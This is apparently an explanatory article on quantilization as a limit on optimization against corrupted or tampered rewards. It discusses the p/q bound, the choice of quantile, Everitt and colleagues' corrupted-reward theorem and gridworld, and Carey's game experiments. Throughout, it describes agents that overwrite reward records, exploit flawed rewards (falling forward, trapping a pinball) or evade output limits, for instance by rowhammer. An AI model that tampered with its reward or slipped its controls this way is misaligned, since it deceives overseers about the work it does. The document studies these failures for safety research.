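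Designers can avoid the need for a ceiling by counting in k only the amounts by which observed reward exceeds true reward, without subtracting any hidden benefits. No term is then negative, so Taylor's bound holds as it stands. In the example with +1 and −1, this gives a k of 0.5 instead of 0, and k/q correctly gives a loss of 1. But good overall results from human workers no longer show that k is small, so somebody has to find the harms even where benefits have offset them.

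The p/q bound holds without these assumptions about implicit reward because it limits the probability of an intervention, which the hidden benefits of honest actions cannot offset.

### A small chance of a very large harm

The p/q bound doesn't account for how much harm an intervention would do. Suppose one draw in a million from the base distribution is an intervention and q is 0.01, so the quantilizer's chance of intervening is at most one in 10,000. If an intervention does a million units of harm, the expected harm can still be 100 units. An ordinary task worth about one unit would not justify that risk, even though the agent will almost certainly do the task honestly.

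The cost bound gives the same figure, since the base distribution's expected harm is one unit and dividing it by q = 0.01 gives 100. Lowering this figure to a hundredth of a unit without changing q would require a base probability of intervention of one in ten billion.

Most interventions that people attempt, such as padding a timesheet, are much less serious than that, so it helps to treat each kind separately. Suppose one draw in a thousand is a petty intervention that does one unit of harm, and one in a billion is a severe intervention that does a million units. With q at 0.01, each kind adds at most 0.1 units to the expected harm, for a total of at most 0.2. The overall chance of an intervention is then about 10%, a thousand times higher than in the previous example, but the expected harm is 500 times lower.

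## What happens as the quantile tightens?

As the quantile fraction q shrinks, a quantilizer's work improves at first and then gets worse because plans that interfere with reward make up a growing share of those it draws from. The best q depends on how common such plans are in the base distribution and how much harm they do.

### The thousand plans at smaller and smaller q

In the example with a thousand equally likely plans, one plan alters the reward record, so p is 0.001. This plan always ranks first, so the chance of intervention is exactly p/q. The last two columns give the average true reward if the intervention is worthless, as before, and if it does 100 units of harm.

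| q | Plans kept | Chance of intervention | Observed reward | True reward, no harm | True reward, harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.451 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| 0.47 | 470 | 0.2% | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 0.857 | 0.847 | −0.153 |
| 0.045 | 45 | 2.2% | 0.883 | 0.861 | −1.36 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 0.907 | 0.807 | −9.19 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 50% | 0.950 | 0.450 | −49.55 |
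| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | −100 |

With a harmless intervention, tightening q from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the true reward. Tightening it further to 0.045 adds only 0.014, and beyond that the true reward falls. At q = 0.002, the true reward is back to its value at q = 1, although the observed reward has more than doubled.

At q = 0.001, which equals p, the top fraction contains only the intervention, so the quantilizer always chooses it, as a maximizer would. Lowering q further changes nothing here. If p were the combined probability of several interventions, a q below p would narrow the choice to the highest-scoring ones.

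The protection is already weak well before this threshold. The chance of intervention is 10% when q is ten times p, and 50% when q is twice p. To keep the chance at or below r, designers therefore need a q of at least p/r. If p is one in a million and they will accept a chance of one in 10,000, q must be at least 0.01.

### The best value of q

Let H be the harm that the intervention does. The average true reward is then:

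(1 − p/q) × (average reward of the ordinary plans kept) − (p/q) × H

The ordinary plans' rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, so those in the top fraction average about 0.9 − 0.45q. Substituting this and dropping terms smaller than 0.001 gives:

average true reward ≈ 0.9 − 0.45q − p(H + 0.9)/q

The term 0.45q is the loss from keeping mediocre plans. The last term is the loss from interventions, which includes the harm and the work, worth about 0.9, that doesn't get done. A smaller q reduces the first loss and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

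best q ≈ √(p(H + 0.9) / 0.45)

With p = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

- For H = 0, the best q is √0.002, or about 0.045. Each loss is then about 0.02, which leaves a true reward of 0.86.
- For H = 100, the best q is √0.224, or about 0.47. Each loss is about 0.21, which leaves 0.47.
- For H = 1,000, the formula gives 1.49. Since q cannot exceed 1, the best choice is q = 1, which means no selection at all.

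In the last case even imitation has an average true reward of about −0.55, so it would be better not to do the task. Selection stops being worthwhile at a harm of about 450 units, which is also where the workers' own tampering cancels out all the good they do. These two points coincide because the ordinary rewards are spread evenly down to 0, and they could differ if the rewards were spread another way.

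The best q grows with the square root of p, so quadrupling p only doubles it. But a base distribution with a much smaller p still helps a great deal. If p were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the best q for a harm of 100 would fall from 0.47 to 0.015, and the true reward would rise from 0.47 to 0.89, which no choice of q can achieve with the original distribution.

The numbers are specific to this example, but the same trade-off applies to the guarantee from the previous section, which is the average observed reward minus k/q. If the base distribution had no hidden cost, k would be zero and a smaller q would never lower the guarantee. If all plans scored the same, selection would gain nothing and q = 1 would be best. With some hidden cost and a ceiling on observed reward, k/q eventually exceeds any possible gain as q shrinks towards zero, so the guarantee is highest at some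 q above zero.

### Setting q without knowing the harm

Designers would rarely know p or H. Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), objects to choosing q from a limit on expected cost, because designers know neither the cost of each plan nor where to set the limit.

Checking human behaviour gives only a rough estimate of p. If auditors examine 3,000 randomly chosen plans and find no interventions, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about one in a thousand. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million plans without an intervention. H is even harder to estimate, because the worst interventions may never have happened.

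In the example, setting q too low loses about ten times as much true reward as setting it too high. If designers think the intervention is harmless and set q at 0.045, but it does 100 units of harm, they get a true reward of −1.36 instead of 0.475. If they expect that harm and set q at 0.47, but the intervention is harmless, they get 0.69 instead of 0.86. Designers who are unsure should therefore choose a larger q than their best estimate suggests.

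Gillen proposes setting q by how well the agent understands what its designers value. The agent has a probability distribution over the true value of each plan. Designers test this distribution on human plans whose value they know, and use the results to bound its average error on similar plans. If the error measure is shifted so that it is never negative, selecting the top fraction q can multiply that average error by at most 1/q. The agent then looks for the selection rule with the highest expected value in the worst case the bound allows. The better its estimates have done in tests, the harder it optimizes. The resulting rule is often a quantilizer, but in some of Gillen's toy examples it also discards the very highest-ranked plans, where the estimates are too noisy.

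This replaces a guess about harm with something designers can measure, but the measurement may be loose. Gillen mentions a program for reading handwritten digits whose error had a theoretical ceiling of about 16% but was actually about 1.8%. If designers overestimated k ninefold in the thousand-plan example, they would choose a q about three times too large. Tests on a few thousand plans would also probably miss a one-in-a-million intervention, so designers would learn little from them about harm that only such interventions cause.

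An alternative is for the agent to account for possible errors itself and then maximize. The *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, states that maximizing expected value is always best for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective. Such an agent would discount a suspiciously high reading by the right amount. But the report adds that the results can be very sensitive to the agent's initial beliefs. A limit on optimization is useful mainly when designers don't trust those beliefs.

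There is also pressure to make q too small. In the table, the observed reward rises at every step, from 0.451 at q = 1 to a perfect 1 at q = 0.001. A company that judged its system by observed reward would see an improvement each time it lowered q, including at the last step, when the system stopped doing the task altogether. If a competitor's system scored higher, the company would have another reason to lower q. Gillen concedes that his method limits capabilities "in a way that will be tempting to bypass".

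In practice, tightening the quantile doesn't always produce even the expected gain. Carey trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three games, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01, and gave them a reward that differed from what he wanted. In a game with a simulated hopping robot, the reward was how far the robot leaned forward, while the true aim was to stay up and travel. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation at the true aim, but those with larger q did barely better than imitation. In the other two games, driving a car up a hill and pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In pinball, a smaller q did not reliably raise even the reward they were given.

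A lack of data may be part of the reason. Carey had 3,835 recordings for the robot but only 380 for pinball, so the top 1% contained about 38 robot recordings and four pinball recordings. A model trained on four games may play badly. A quantilizer that learns from demonstrations can therefore run short of examples long before q gets close to p.

### How cost grows along the ranking

The example of the thousand plans is convenient because many good ordinary plans rank just below a single bad one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considered other distributions by sketching each action's hidden cost against its observed reward.

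In his favourable case, most actions have a modest reward and a low cost. A smaller group has a higher reward and still a low cost. A much smaller group has the highest reward of all, but at an enormous cost. A quantilizer does well here if its top fraction consists mostly of the middle group. It can fail in two ways:

- If q is too large, the top fraction includes too many mediocre actions, and the agent achieves little. This is what happens to the thousand plans at q = 1.
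- If q is too small, only the costly group is left. This happens at q = 0.001.

In the unfavourable case there is no middle group, and the only way to get a high reward is to incur a high cost. Suppose that every worker who reports a score above 0.6 has padded the record. The top tenth would then contain only padded records, and a smaller q would not help. In Armstrong's view, the designers have chosen a terrible reward. A larger q would limit the damage, but mostly by abandoning selection for high reward.

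Choosing q well therefore requires knowing whether a middle group exists and how large it is. The agent can calculate the observed rewards in the sketch but not the hidden costs, because if somebody could calculate a cost, they could add it to the reward.

Armstrong also considered a rule that draws from all actions whose reward is within some percentage of the maximum. This rule is less likely than a quantilizer to keep mediocre actions but more likely to keep only harmful ones. In the thousand-plan example, a 20% threshold keeps the intervention and the 111 ordinary plans that score at least 0.8, so the chance of intervention is about 0.9%. But if altering the record produced a reading of 2 instead of 1, the agent would always intervene, because no ordinary plan would come within 20% of that reading, whereas a quantilizer's choice would not change.

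He therefore suggested combining this rule with a capped reward and an easy task. The designers might ask for one paperclip, cap the reward at one, and give the agent some metal, simple machinery for melting it and a manipulator arm. They can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists because they can see how they would make a paperclip themselves. If one safe plan has a reward near the cap, many similar safe plans probably do too, so the agent has a good chance of drawing one of them. This deliberately creates a middle group, but it depends on whether people can foresee a safe solution, which is plausible for a paperclip but much less so for a task that nobody yet knows how to do.

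Whether tightening backfires also depends on how often very large errors occur, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved for optimization in general. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about language models trained on a reward learned from human judgements. Developers usually penalize such a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and weakening this penalty is comparable to shrinking q. If very large errors in the reward are extremely rare, the best policies can achieve ever higher true value as the penalty weakens. If such errors are more common, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

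The paper's measurements of the errors in existing reward models were consistent with the safer case. This is encouraging for systems that can only choose what text to submit for scoring, but less relevant to an agent that could overwrite the score.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

Each halving of q makes a quantilizer twice as selective, so one can measure its optimization pressure in bits, as log<sub>2</sub>(1/q). A q of 0.25 is 2 bits, 0.001 is about 10, and one in a million is about 20. Gillen suggests that a quantilizer with q = 0.001 and a human base distribution is roughly as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person, though he warns against trusting this intuition too far.

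In a November 2021 LessWrong post listed in *Quantilization*, itaibn0 used this measure to argue that quantilizers are a failure. A quantilizer, itaibn0 claimed, is for all practical purposes a maximizer restricted to strategies it can write down in about log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and, according to itaibn0, had generally found this unsatisfactory. If quantilizers are equivalent to AIs restricted in this way, they should be no more satisfactory.

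The argument for equivalence has two halves, and both allow for a constant number of extra bits.

1. *A quantilizer does at least as well as the restricted maximizer.* Take the best strategy that fits into n bits. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, a random draw will produce this one with a probability of roughly 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. Once q is no larger than that probability, the strategy fills the whole top fraction unless better ones rank above it. The quantilizer then does at least as well.
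2. *The restricted maximizer does at least as well as a quantilizer.* Use a fixed random-number program to generate a long list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 2<sup>n</sup> of them will be in the top 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so the first such strategy should appear within a small multiple of 2<sup>n</sup> entries. Stating its position on the list takes about n bits. The maximizer can therefore output a short instruction to carry out the strategy at that position.

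The first half depends on the base distribution, which was the focus of the replies to the post. When one commenter asked whether the distribution was assumed to be uniform, itaibn0 answered that it was enough for a strategy that takes n bits to specify to turn up in about one in 2<sup>n</sup> random strategies. This is plausible for random sequences of commands, but there is no reason to expect it of human behaviour. A plan to seize the reward channel might have a short description even though almost no worker would carry it out.

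Another commenter compared two base distributions for a humanoid robot making coffee. If the distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor, so q has to be extremely small before the robot does anything useful. If it consists of the commands people give with a joystick, and they succeed about half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 outperforms them with only 2 bits of optimization. A further reply called this the key point, because quantilizers are only safe or smart relative to some base distribution. Gillen similarly replies to critics of quantilizers that finding anything useful in a uniform distribution over plans would take a great deal of optimization.

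According to these replies, the equivalence holds in some form but does not show that quantilizers are a failure. Suppose a maximizer can use its 2 bits only to pick one of four plans drawn from human behaviour. It can intervene only if at least one of the four is an intervention, so its chance of intervening is at most 4p, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.25. The restriction protects the operators because the plans come from human behaviour. They would have no such protection if a powerful machine used its 2 bits to choose among four extreme plans.

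Bits are another way to express the threshold at q = p. Selecting an intervention that turns up once in a thousand draws takes about 10 bits, and selecting one that turns up once in a million takes about 20. A quantilizer allowed at least that many bits can select the intervention every time. If the base distribution is random motor commands, even making coffee might take hundreds of bits, and a quantilizer allowed that many could also select any intervention that takes fewer. Ordinary useful work takes only a few bits when the base distribution is human behaviour, so designers can set the limit far below what a rare intervention would need.

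The commenter with the coffee robot also cautioned that it matters how engineers build the system. In theory, a quantilizer of human behaviour and a powerful AI that sends 2 bits to a human imitator may produce the same actions. But the powerful AI might be more likely to find some other way to affect the world, which the 2-bit limit would not restrict. For example, it could use rowhammer, a hardware attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

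## How do quantilizers fare when the observed reward can be wrong?

In theory and in small experiments, quantilizers earn more true reward than maximizers when some observed rewards are false. The size of this advantage depends mainly on whether honest ways of earning a high reward outnumber the false readings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves such a guarantee and tests it in a simulation. Carey's 2019 experiments with recorded human play provide a second test.

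### A world with false readings

Everitt and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states, such as the places where a household robot could be. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function converts the true reward into the observed reward, which is the only reward the agent receives. A state is corrupt if its true and observed rewards differ. In one of their examples, a robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the shower gives an observed reward of 1 whatever its true reward is. The model also covers deliberate interventions, where an agent hijacks its reward channel and so enters a state where the observed reward is high and the true reward may be zero.

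"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is the true reward it gives up compared with an agent that knows from the start which states are corrupt. Averaged over time steps, regret lies between 0 and 1. Worst-case regret is the highest regret the agent could have in any world that fits what its designers know.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that no agent is guaranteed to do well if the designers know nothing about the corruption. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that every state keeps the same observed reward. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns an average true reward of 0.9 in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half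 that of the worst possible agent. The robot, for example, cannot tell from its observations whether the shower's reading is false and the reading for baking cakes is true, or the reverse.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m states are corrupt. They don't assume that observed rewards are close to the true rewards, because a corrupt state like the shower can have an observed reward of 1 when its true reward is 0.

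This limit alone does not protect a maximizer, or a more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects. Once either agent has visited every state, it settles on one state. But there can be another world with the same observed rewards in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. This requires only two corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which both agents have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, which gives a regret of 0.999 with 1,000 states.

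Letting the agent learn about a state's reward from outside that state can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a false reading against. With other sources, it can compare reports. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it ought to be in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state that the designers know to be safe, or from more than 2m states, because most of the reports are then correct. They propose quantilization for cases where the agent has no such reports.

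### Drawing from the high-reward states

Their quantilizing agent first wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays.

Unlike Taylor's rule, which sets a share of probability, this rule sets a minimum reward and gives every state the same base probability. The p/q bound still applies. If K of the |S| states reach the threshold, q is K/|S|. The chance p that a state drawn from all |S| is corrupt is at most m/|S|. The agent therefore settles in a corrupt state with probability at most p/q, which is at most m/K.

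The bound on regret follows in four steps:

1. If the agent avoids the corrupt states, its true reward is at least δ. If it doesn't, its true reward is at least 0. Its average true reward is therefore at least δ × (1 − m/K).
2. Assume that high rewards are plentiful, in the sense that for every δ, at least a share 1 − δ of all states have a true reward of δ or more. Then K is at least (1 − δ)|S|, and the average true reward is at least δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)|S|)).
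3. A higher δ raises the reward from honest states but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt state more likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, δ = 1 − √(m/|S|).
4. With this δ, both factors equal 1 − √(m/|S|), so the average true reward is at least (1 − √(m/|S|))². No agent can earn more than 1 per step, so regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))².

A corrupt state may also drop off the list because its observed reward is too low, which makes K smaller than assumed in the second step. The final bound still holds, because each such state leaves one fewer of the m corrupt states able to mislead the agent.

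| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Guaranteed true reward | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Everitt and colleagues use the first row as an example. With 1,000 states and one of them corrupt, at least 32 states reach the threshold, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of settling in the corrupt one. The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads because, when the corrupt share is small, the limit on regret is roughly twice the square root of that share. Reducing the limit to a tenth therefore requires reducing the corrupt share to a hundredth.

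Choosing at random helps only because the bound is for the worst case. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would not help if states were corrupted at random. But in the shower example and the boat-racing game, the false readings are exactly the ones that attract the agent.

### When high rewards are scarce

The bound depends most on high rewards being common. At least half of all states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often sparse in practice, but expect some weaker version of the assumption to hold in many settings because there are usually many ways to get reward. If only one uncorrupted state had a high reward, the list would contain that state and the corrupt one, and the agent would settle in the corrupt one half the time, no matter how many low-reward states there were.

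The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other and to stay in whichever state it chooses. The paper concedes that the second requirement typically fails outside toy problems. The first rules out traps, which matters a great deal for reward interventions because the agent visits every state, including every corrupt one, before it makes its choice. A robot can walk out of the shower after a minute, but an agent that has seized its reward channel even once may already have done lasting damage.

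Two more features of the model make it milder than the problem Cohen describes. The lowest possible true reward is 0, so a corrupt state can waste the agent's time but cannot cause a catastrophe. The corrupt states are also fixed in advance. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's own actions can change the corruption, for instance by building a device that feeds it false observations. The bound assumes that m is fixed, so it gives no protection against an agent that can increase m.

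### Why random actions or random policies are not enough

Everitt and colleagues use a world with two states to show that the epsilon-greedy and softmax rules offer no comparable guarantee. The honest state has a true and observed reward of 0.99, while the corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One action leads to the honest state and 99 lead to the corrupt one. An epsilon-greedy agent prefers the actions that lead to the corrupt state, and even when it acts at random it picks one of them 99% of the time. Softmax gives each of those actions a higher probability than the honest one. Both agents average a true reward below 0.01, no matter how much randomness the designers add. The quantilizing agent averages about 0.5 because it picks at random between the two states instead of among the 100 actions.

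A quantilizer that gave all 100 actions equal base probability would fail too, since p would be 0.99. The quantilizing agent does better because only half of the states are corrupt, so a uniform base distribution over states is much safer here than one over actions.

In most tasks an agent cannot collect a high reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose a whole plan, called a policy. A quantilizer can be extended to these tasks by picking at random among the policies with a high observed reward, but this can fail. Suppose there are many ways to enter and leave a single corrupt state with a very high observed reward. Each way is a different policy, and all of them may have a higher observed reward than the policies that earn their reward elsewhere. The agent then chooses at random among different routes to the same false reward.

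Everitt and colleagues fix this by requiring the candidate policies to get their reward in different states. They define a state's contribution to a policy as the long-run share of time the policy spends there, multiplied by the state's observed reward. A set of states supports a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ divided by the number of states in the set. For example, suppose a policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four states and observes a reward of 1 in two of them. Those two states contribute 1/4 each, so they support the policy at δ = 1/2.

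The general agent works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each state contributes to every policy.
2. Choose sets of states that do not overlap, each supporting some policy at level δ, and cover as many states as possible.
3. Pick a state at random from all the sets combined.
4. Follow the policy that this state's set supports.

Because the candidates' supporting sets don't overlap, a corrupt state can help support only one candidate, even if many policies pass through it. The agent also favours policies with large supporting sets, and one false reading does less damage to a policy that earns its reward in many states.

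Regret is now at most 1 − δ(1 − m/K), where K is the number of states in all the sets combined. The form is the same as before, but δ is usually much lower because agents spend time travelling. Suppose there are ten circuits like the one above, with no states in common and one corrupt state among the 20 rewarding ones. The guaranteed true reward is 0.5 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.475, so regret is at most 0.525. Travelling contributes more to this limit than corruption does, because the bound compares the agent with a perfect reward of 1 at every step. Where rewarding states are far apart, δ has to be close to 0 and the guarantee is weak, although it still keeps regret below 1.

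Everitt and colleagues treat the general agent as purely theoretical. On a grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves, it would have to evaluate 5<sup>25</sup> policies, or about 300 quadrillion, even counting only those that always make the same move on a given tile. They speculate about a practical version in the boat-racing game, where going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. There, a quantilizer could probably give up about a fifth of its observed reward and choose from a wide range of strategies that win the race.

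### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilizing agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and every other tile gave 0.1. Walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay where it was.

They compared quantilizing agents at three thresholds with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns how much reward each action leads to. One version acted at random 10% of the time, and the other chose actions using softmax. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table shows average true reward, and its last row gives the average implied by the quantilizing agent's definition.

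| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Expected for any of these δ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Epsilon-greedy Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, and its observed reward was about 0.92. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents had observed rewards between 0.92 and 0.94, so an operator who saw only those numbers could hardly have told the agents apart. But the quantilizing agents received at least 16 times as much true reward as the Q-learning agent.

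Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile reach any of the three thresholds, so the agent picks among those tiles. It should average half of 0.9 with one goal tile, two thirds of 0.9 with two, and four fifths of 0.9 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles roughly match these values.

With one goal tile, however, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the true reward from 0.378 to 0.049. The harm that comes from tightening q can't explain this drop, because all three thresholds admit the same two tiles. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the average of 100 runs should nearly always land within 0.1 of 0.45. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the drop. Presumably something in the way the program explored the grid or chose its tile led it to the corrupt one far more than half the time. Until somebody finds the cause, the result is poor evidence about thresholds, though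 it is a reminder that the guarantee covers the rule and not any particular program.

For one corrupt state in 25, the theorem's threshold is also 0.8, with a guaranteed true reward of 0.64. The guarantee does not cover this grid, however, because it requires at least 13 tiles with a true reward of 0.5 or more, and the grid never has more than four.

True reward varied greatly from run to run. With two or four goal tiles, the standard deviations for the quantilizing agents ranged from 0.32 to 0.45. The variation is this large because the agent picks one tile and stays there, so a run earns either about 0.9 per step or almost nothing. An average of 0.6 means that about two runs in three went well, while in the third the agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. A company that deployed one such agent could get either result.

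### Human demonstrations in three games

A uniform distribution over 25 tiles is very different from the human base distribution that Taylor had in mind. Carey's quantilizers came closer because they imitated recordings of people playing three games.

| Game | Demonstrations | Reward given | True aim | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
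| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers had a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines in all three games, but the results support this only for the comparison with maximizers.

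The clear win in Hopper came with q at 0.01, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that setting was tested. Its description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q, while the figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The figure is probably right, because the discussion of the results also mentions 0.01. Each result in the figure comes from only five training runs.

Hopper still illustrates well how a quantilizer is supposed to work. Among the human players, leaning forward was correlated with doing well, so the recordings with the most lean were also better than average by the true measure. The maximizer leaned far beyond what was useful and fell over. By imitating the top recordings, the quantilizer benefited from this correlation and avoided the extreme lean at which it no longer held.

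Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the quantilizer has a theoretical guarantee, because the hidden part of the reward there can never be positive. In practice, quantilizers did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee, perhaps because there were so few pinball recordings. The experiment therefore offers little support for the guarantee.

The Hopper agents also departed from Taylor's rule in how they chose actions. For each joint, a small neural network predicted how likely a player was to push one way, push the other way or do nothing, and the agent took the average of these movements instead of drawing one at random. If players pushed forward half the time and backward half the time, the agent would not push at all, although no player ever chose that. The 1/q limit on likelihood ratios does not cover such an agent, because the average may be an action outside the base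 distribution.

Agents in the three games could exploit a badly chosen reward, but they could not alter their own score or control how the reward reached them. The corrupt tile in the gridworld is closer to a reward intervention, although the experimenters had put the false reading there and the agent only had to walk to it.

Errors can also come from the agent's own predictions. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 for a planner that rates its plans with a learned model of the world. Such a planner can rate a plan highly because the model wrongly predicts the plan's effects. According to Carey, the researchers did not analyse in much detail why quantilization worked.

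### Tests since 2019

Carey's paper appears to contain the most recent published experiment with an explicit quantilizer. The posts listed in *Quantilization*, such as Vanessa Kosoy's "Computing an exact quantilal policy", tend to be theoretical. Researchers who work on false rewards have mostly tried other remedies.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) starts from Everitt and colleagues' model but assumes that nearby states have similar true rewards, so a corrupt state stands out as a spike in the observed reward. Once the agent has identified the spikes, it can ignore the rewards observed there and use the lowest reward consistent with the surrounding uncorrupted states. This avoids the quantilizer's remaining chance of settling in a corrupt state, but it requires a meaningful measure of distance between states, and the false rewards must stand out.

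Best-of-n sampling draws several outputs from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compares a pessimistic scoring method with three other ways of making this sampling more robust, none of which is an explicit quantilizer.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes an exact calculation with five possible outputs and a flawed score. As selection for high scores gets stronger, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. Taylor's quantilizer gives a curve of the same shape on these numbers, with the true reward peaking at 0.79 when q is 0.2, then dropping to 0.36 at q = 0.04 and 0.10 at q = 0.005. Its peak is higher, but only someone who already knew the true rewards could choose q = 0.2 with confidence.

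Experiments are probably lacking in part because there is no agreed way to build a quantilizer. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues listed as an open question how to build an efficient agent that keeps the guarantees. In a comment on a Forethought newsletter post, one of the people proposing to train risk-averse AI systems still called training a quantilizer an open problem.

Some researchers also doubt that quantilizers would be worth the effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limited optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and so predicts a significant loss of performance. However, a quantilizer can use all its skill to predict the results of its actions, though it does have to pass up good actions along with bad ones. The existing experiments are too small to settle how much performance this loses. On the grid with several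 goal tiles, the quantilizing agents gave up almost no observed reward, but in Video Pinball the quantilizers did worse than even plain imitation.

No published experiment seems to have tested the p/q bound against real reward interventions. A direct test would need a base distribution with a known share of interventions and an agent able to carry them out. Researchers could, for example, collect 10,000 recordings of a game in which players can edit their own score, with exactly ten recordings that include such an edit. If those ten rank at the top, an exact quantilizer would tamper in 1% of its runs at q = 0.1 and in 10% at q = 0.01. A neural network trained on the top 100 recordings might tamper more than 10% of the time if ten examples were enough for it to learn that editing the score works in general, or less often if it learned the edit too poorly to carry it out.

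## Where could a trusted base distribution come from?

The base distribution could be human behaviour, the output of a model that imitates humans, or a uniform distribution over all possible plans. Human behaviour is the safest in theory, but nobody can sample from it exactly. Designers would probably have to use the imitating model instead, which gives some probability to interventions that no person would attempt.

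A good base distribution needs both a low probability p of intervention and enough useful plans for the quantilizer to choose from. Let u be the share of the base distribution that does the task well. To do the task well most of the time, the quantilizer needs a q of about u, and the chance of an intervention is then up to p/u. Designers therefore need p to be small compared with u.

| Base distribution | What it contains | What it leaves out | Likely p |
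|---|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | Ordinary work, mistakes and some falsified records | Anything people cannot or would never do | Very low for drastic interventions, higher for petty ones |
| Learned imitator | The same, plus whatever the imitator cannot rule out | Very little | The human p plus an unknown amount |
| Uniform draw | Every possible plan | Nothing | Possibly tiny, but possibly far larger than u |

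### Random plans and human plans

Suppose an agent types 20 characters on a keyboard with 30 keys. The only useful program takes all 20 characters. A program that overwrites the reward record takes the first 15, and the other five can be anything. In a uniform draw, the probability of an intervention, p, is 1 in 30<sup>15</sup>, and the probability of a useful program, u, is 1 in 30<sup>20</sup>. Interventions are therefore about 24 million times as common as useful programs, so a q small enough to exclude useless typing would select interventions almost every time.

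If the intervention were the longer program, the uniform draw would favour useful work instead. But designers could rely on this only if they knew that every intervention takes more exact steps than the task. The uniform draw worked on the 25-tile grid only because the experimenters chose how many tiles were corrupt.

Human behaviour has a much higher u and excludes interventions beyond human ability, but it includes dishonesty. Workers pad timesheets, and teachers have changed pupils' test answers to raise their school's results. These are reward interventions because they alter the record instead of improving the work.

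People also game targets without altering the record, as when a surgeon turns away risky patients to improve a survival rate. Such gaming doesn't count towards p, but it adds to k, the average hidden cost, which a quantilizer can also multiply by up to 1/q.

People falsify records to raise the score, so falsified records are likely to rank near the top. A quantilizer would therefore falsify records more often than the workers do. Designers might lower p by recording people who have no stake in the score, such as workers on a flat wage, though this would not remove falsification done for other reasons.

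### What an imitator cannot rule out

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen suggested that designers with an exact copy of human behaviour could set q as low as one in a trillion. He thought the resulting agent would be very useful but still unlikely to take over the world, because it would never do anything that humans would never do.

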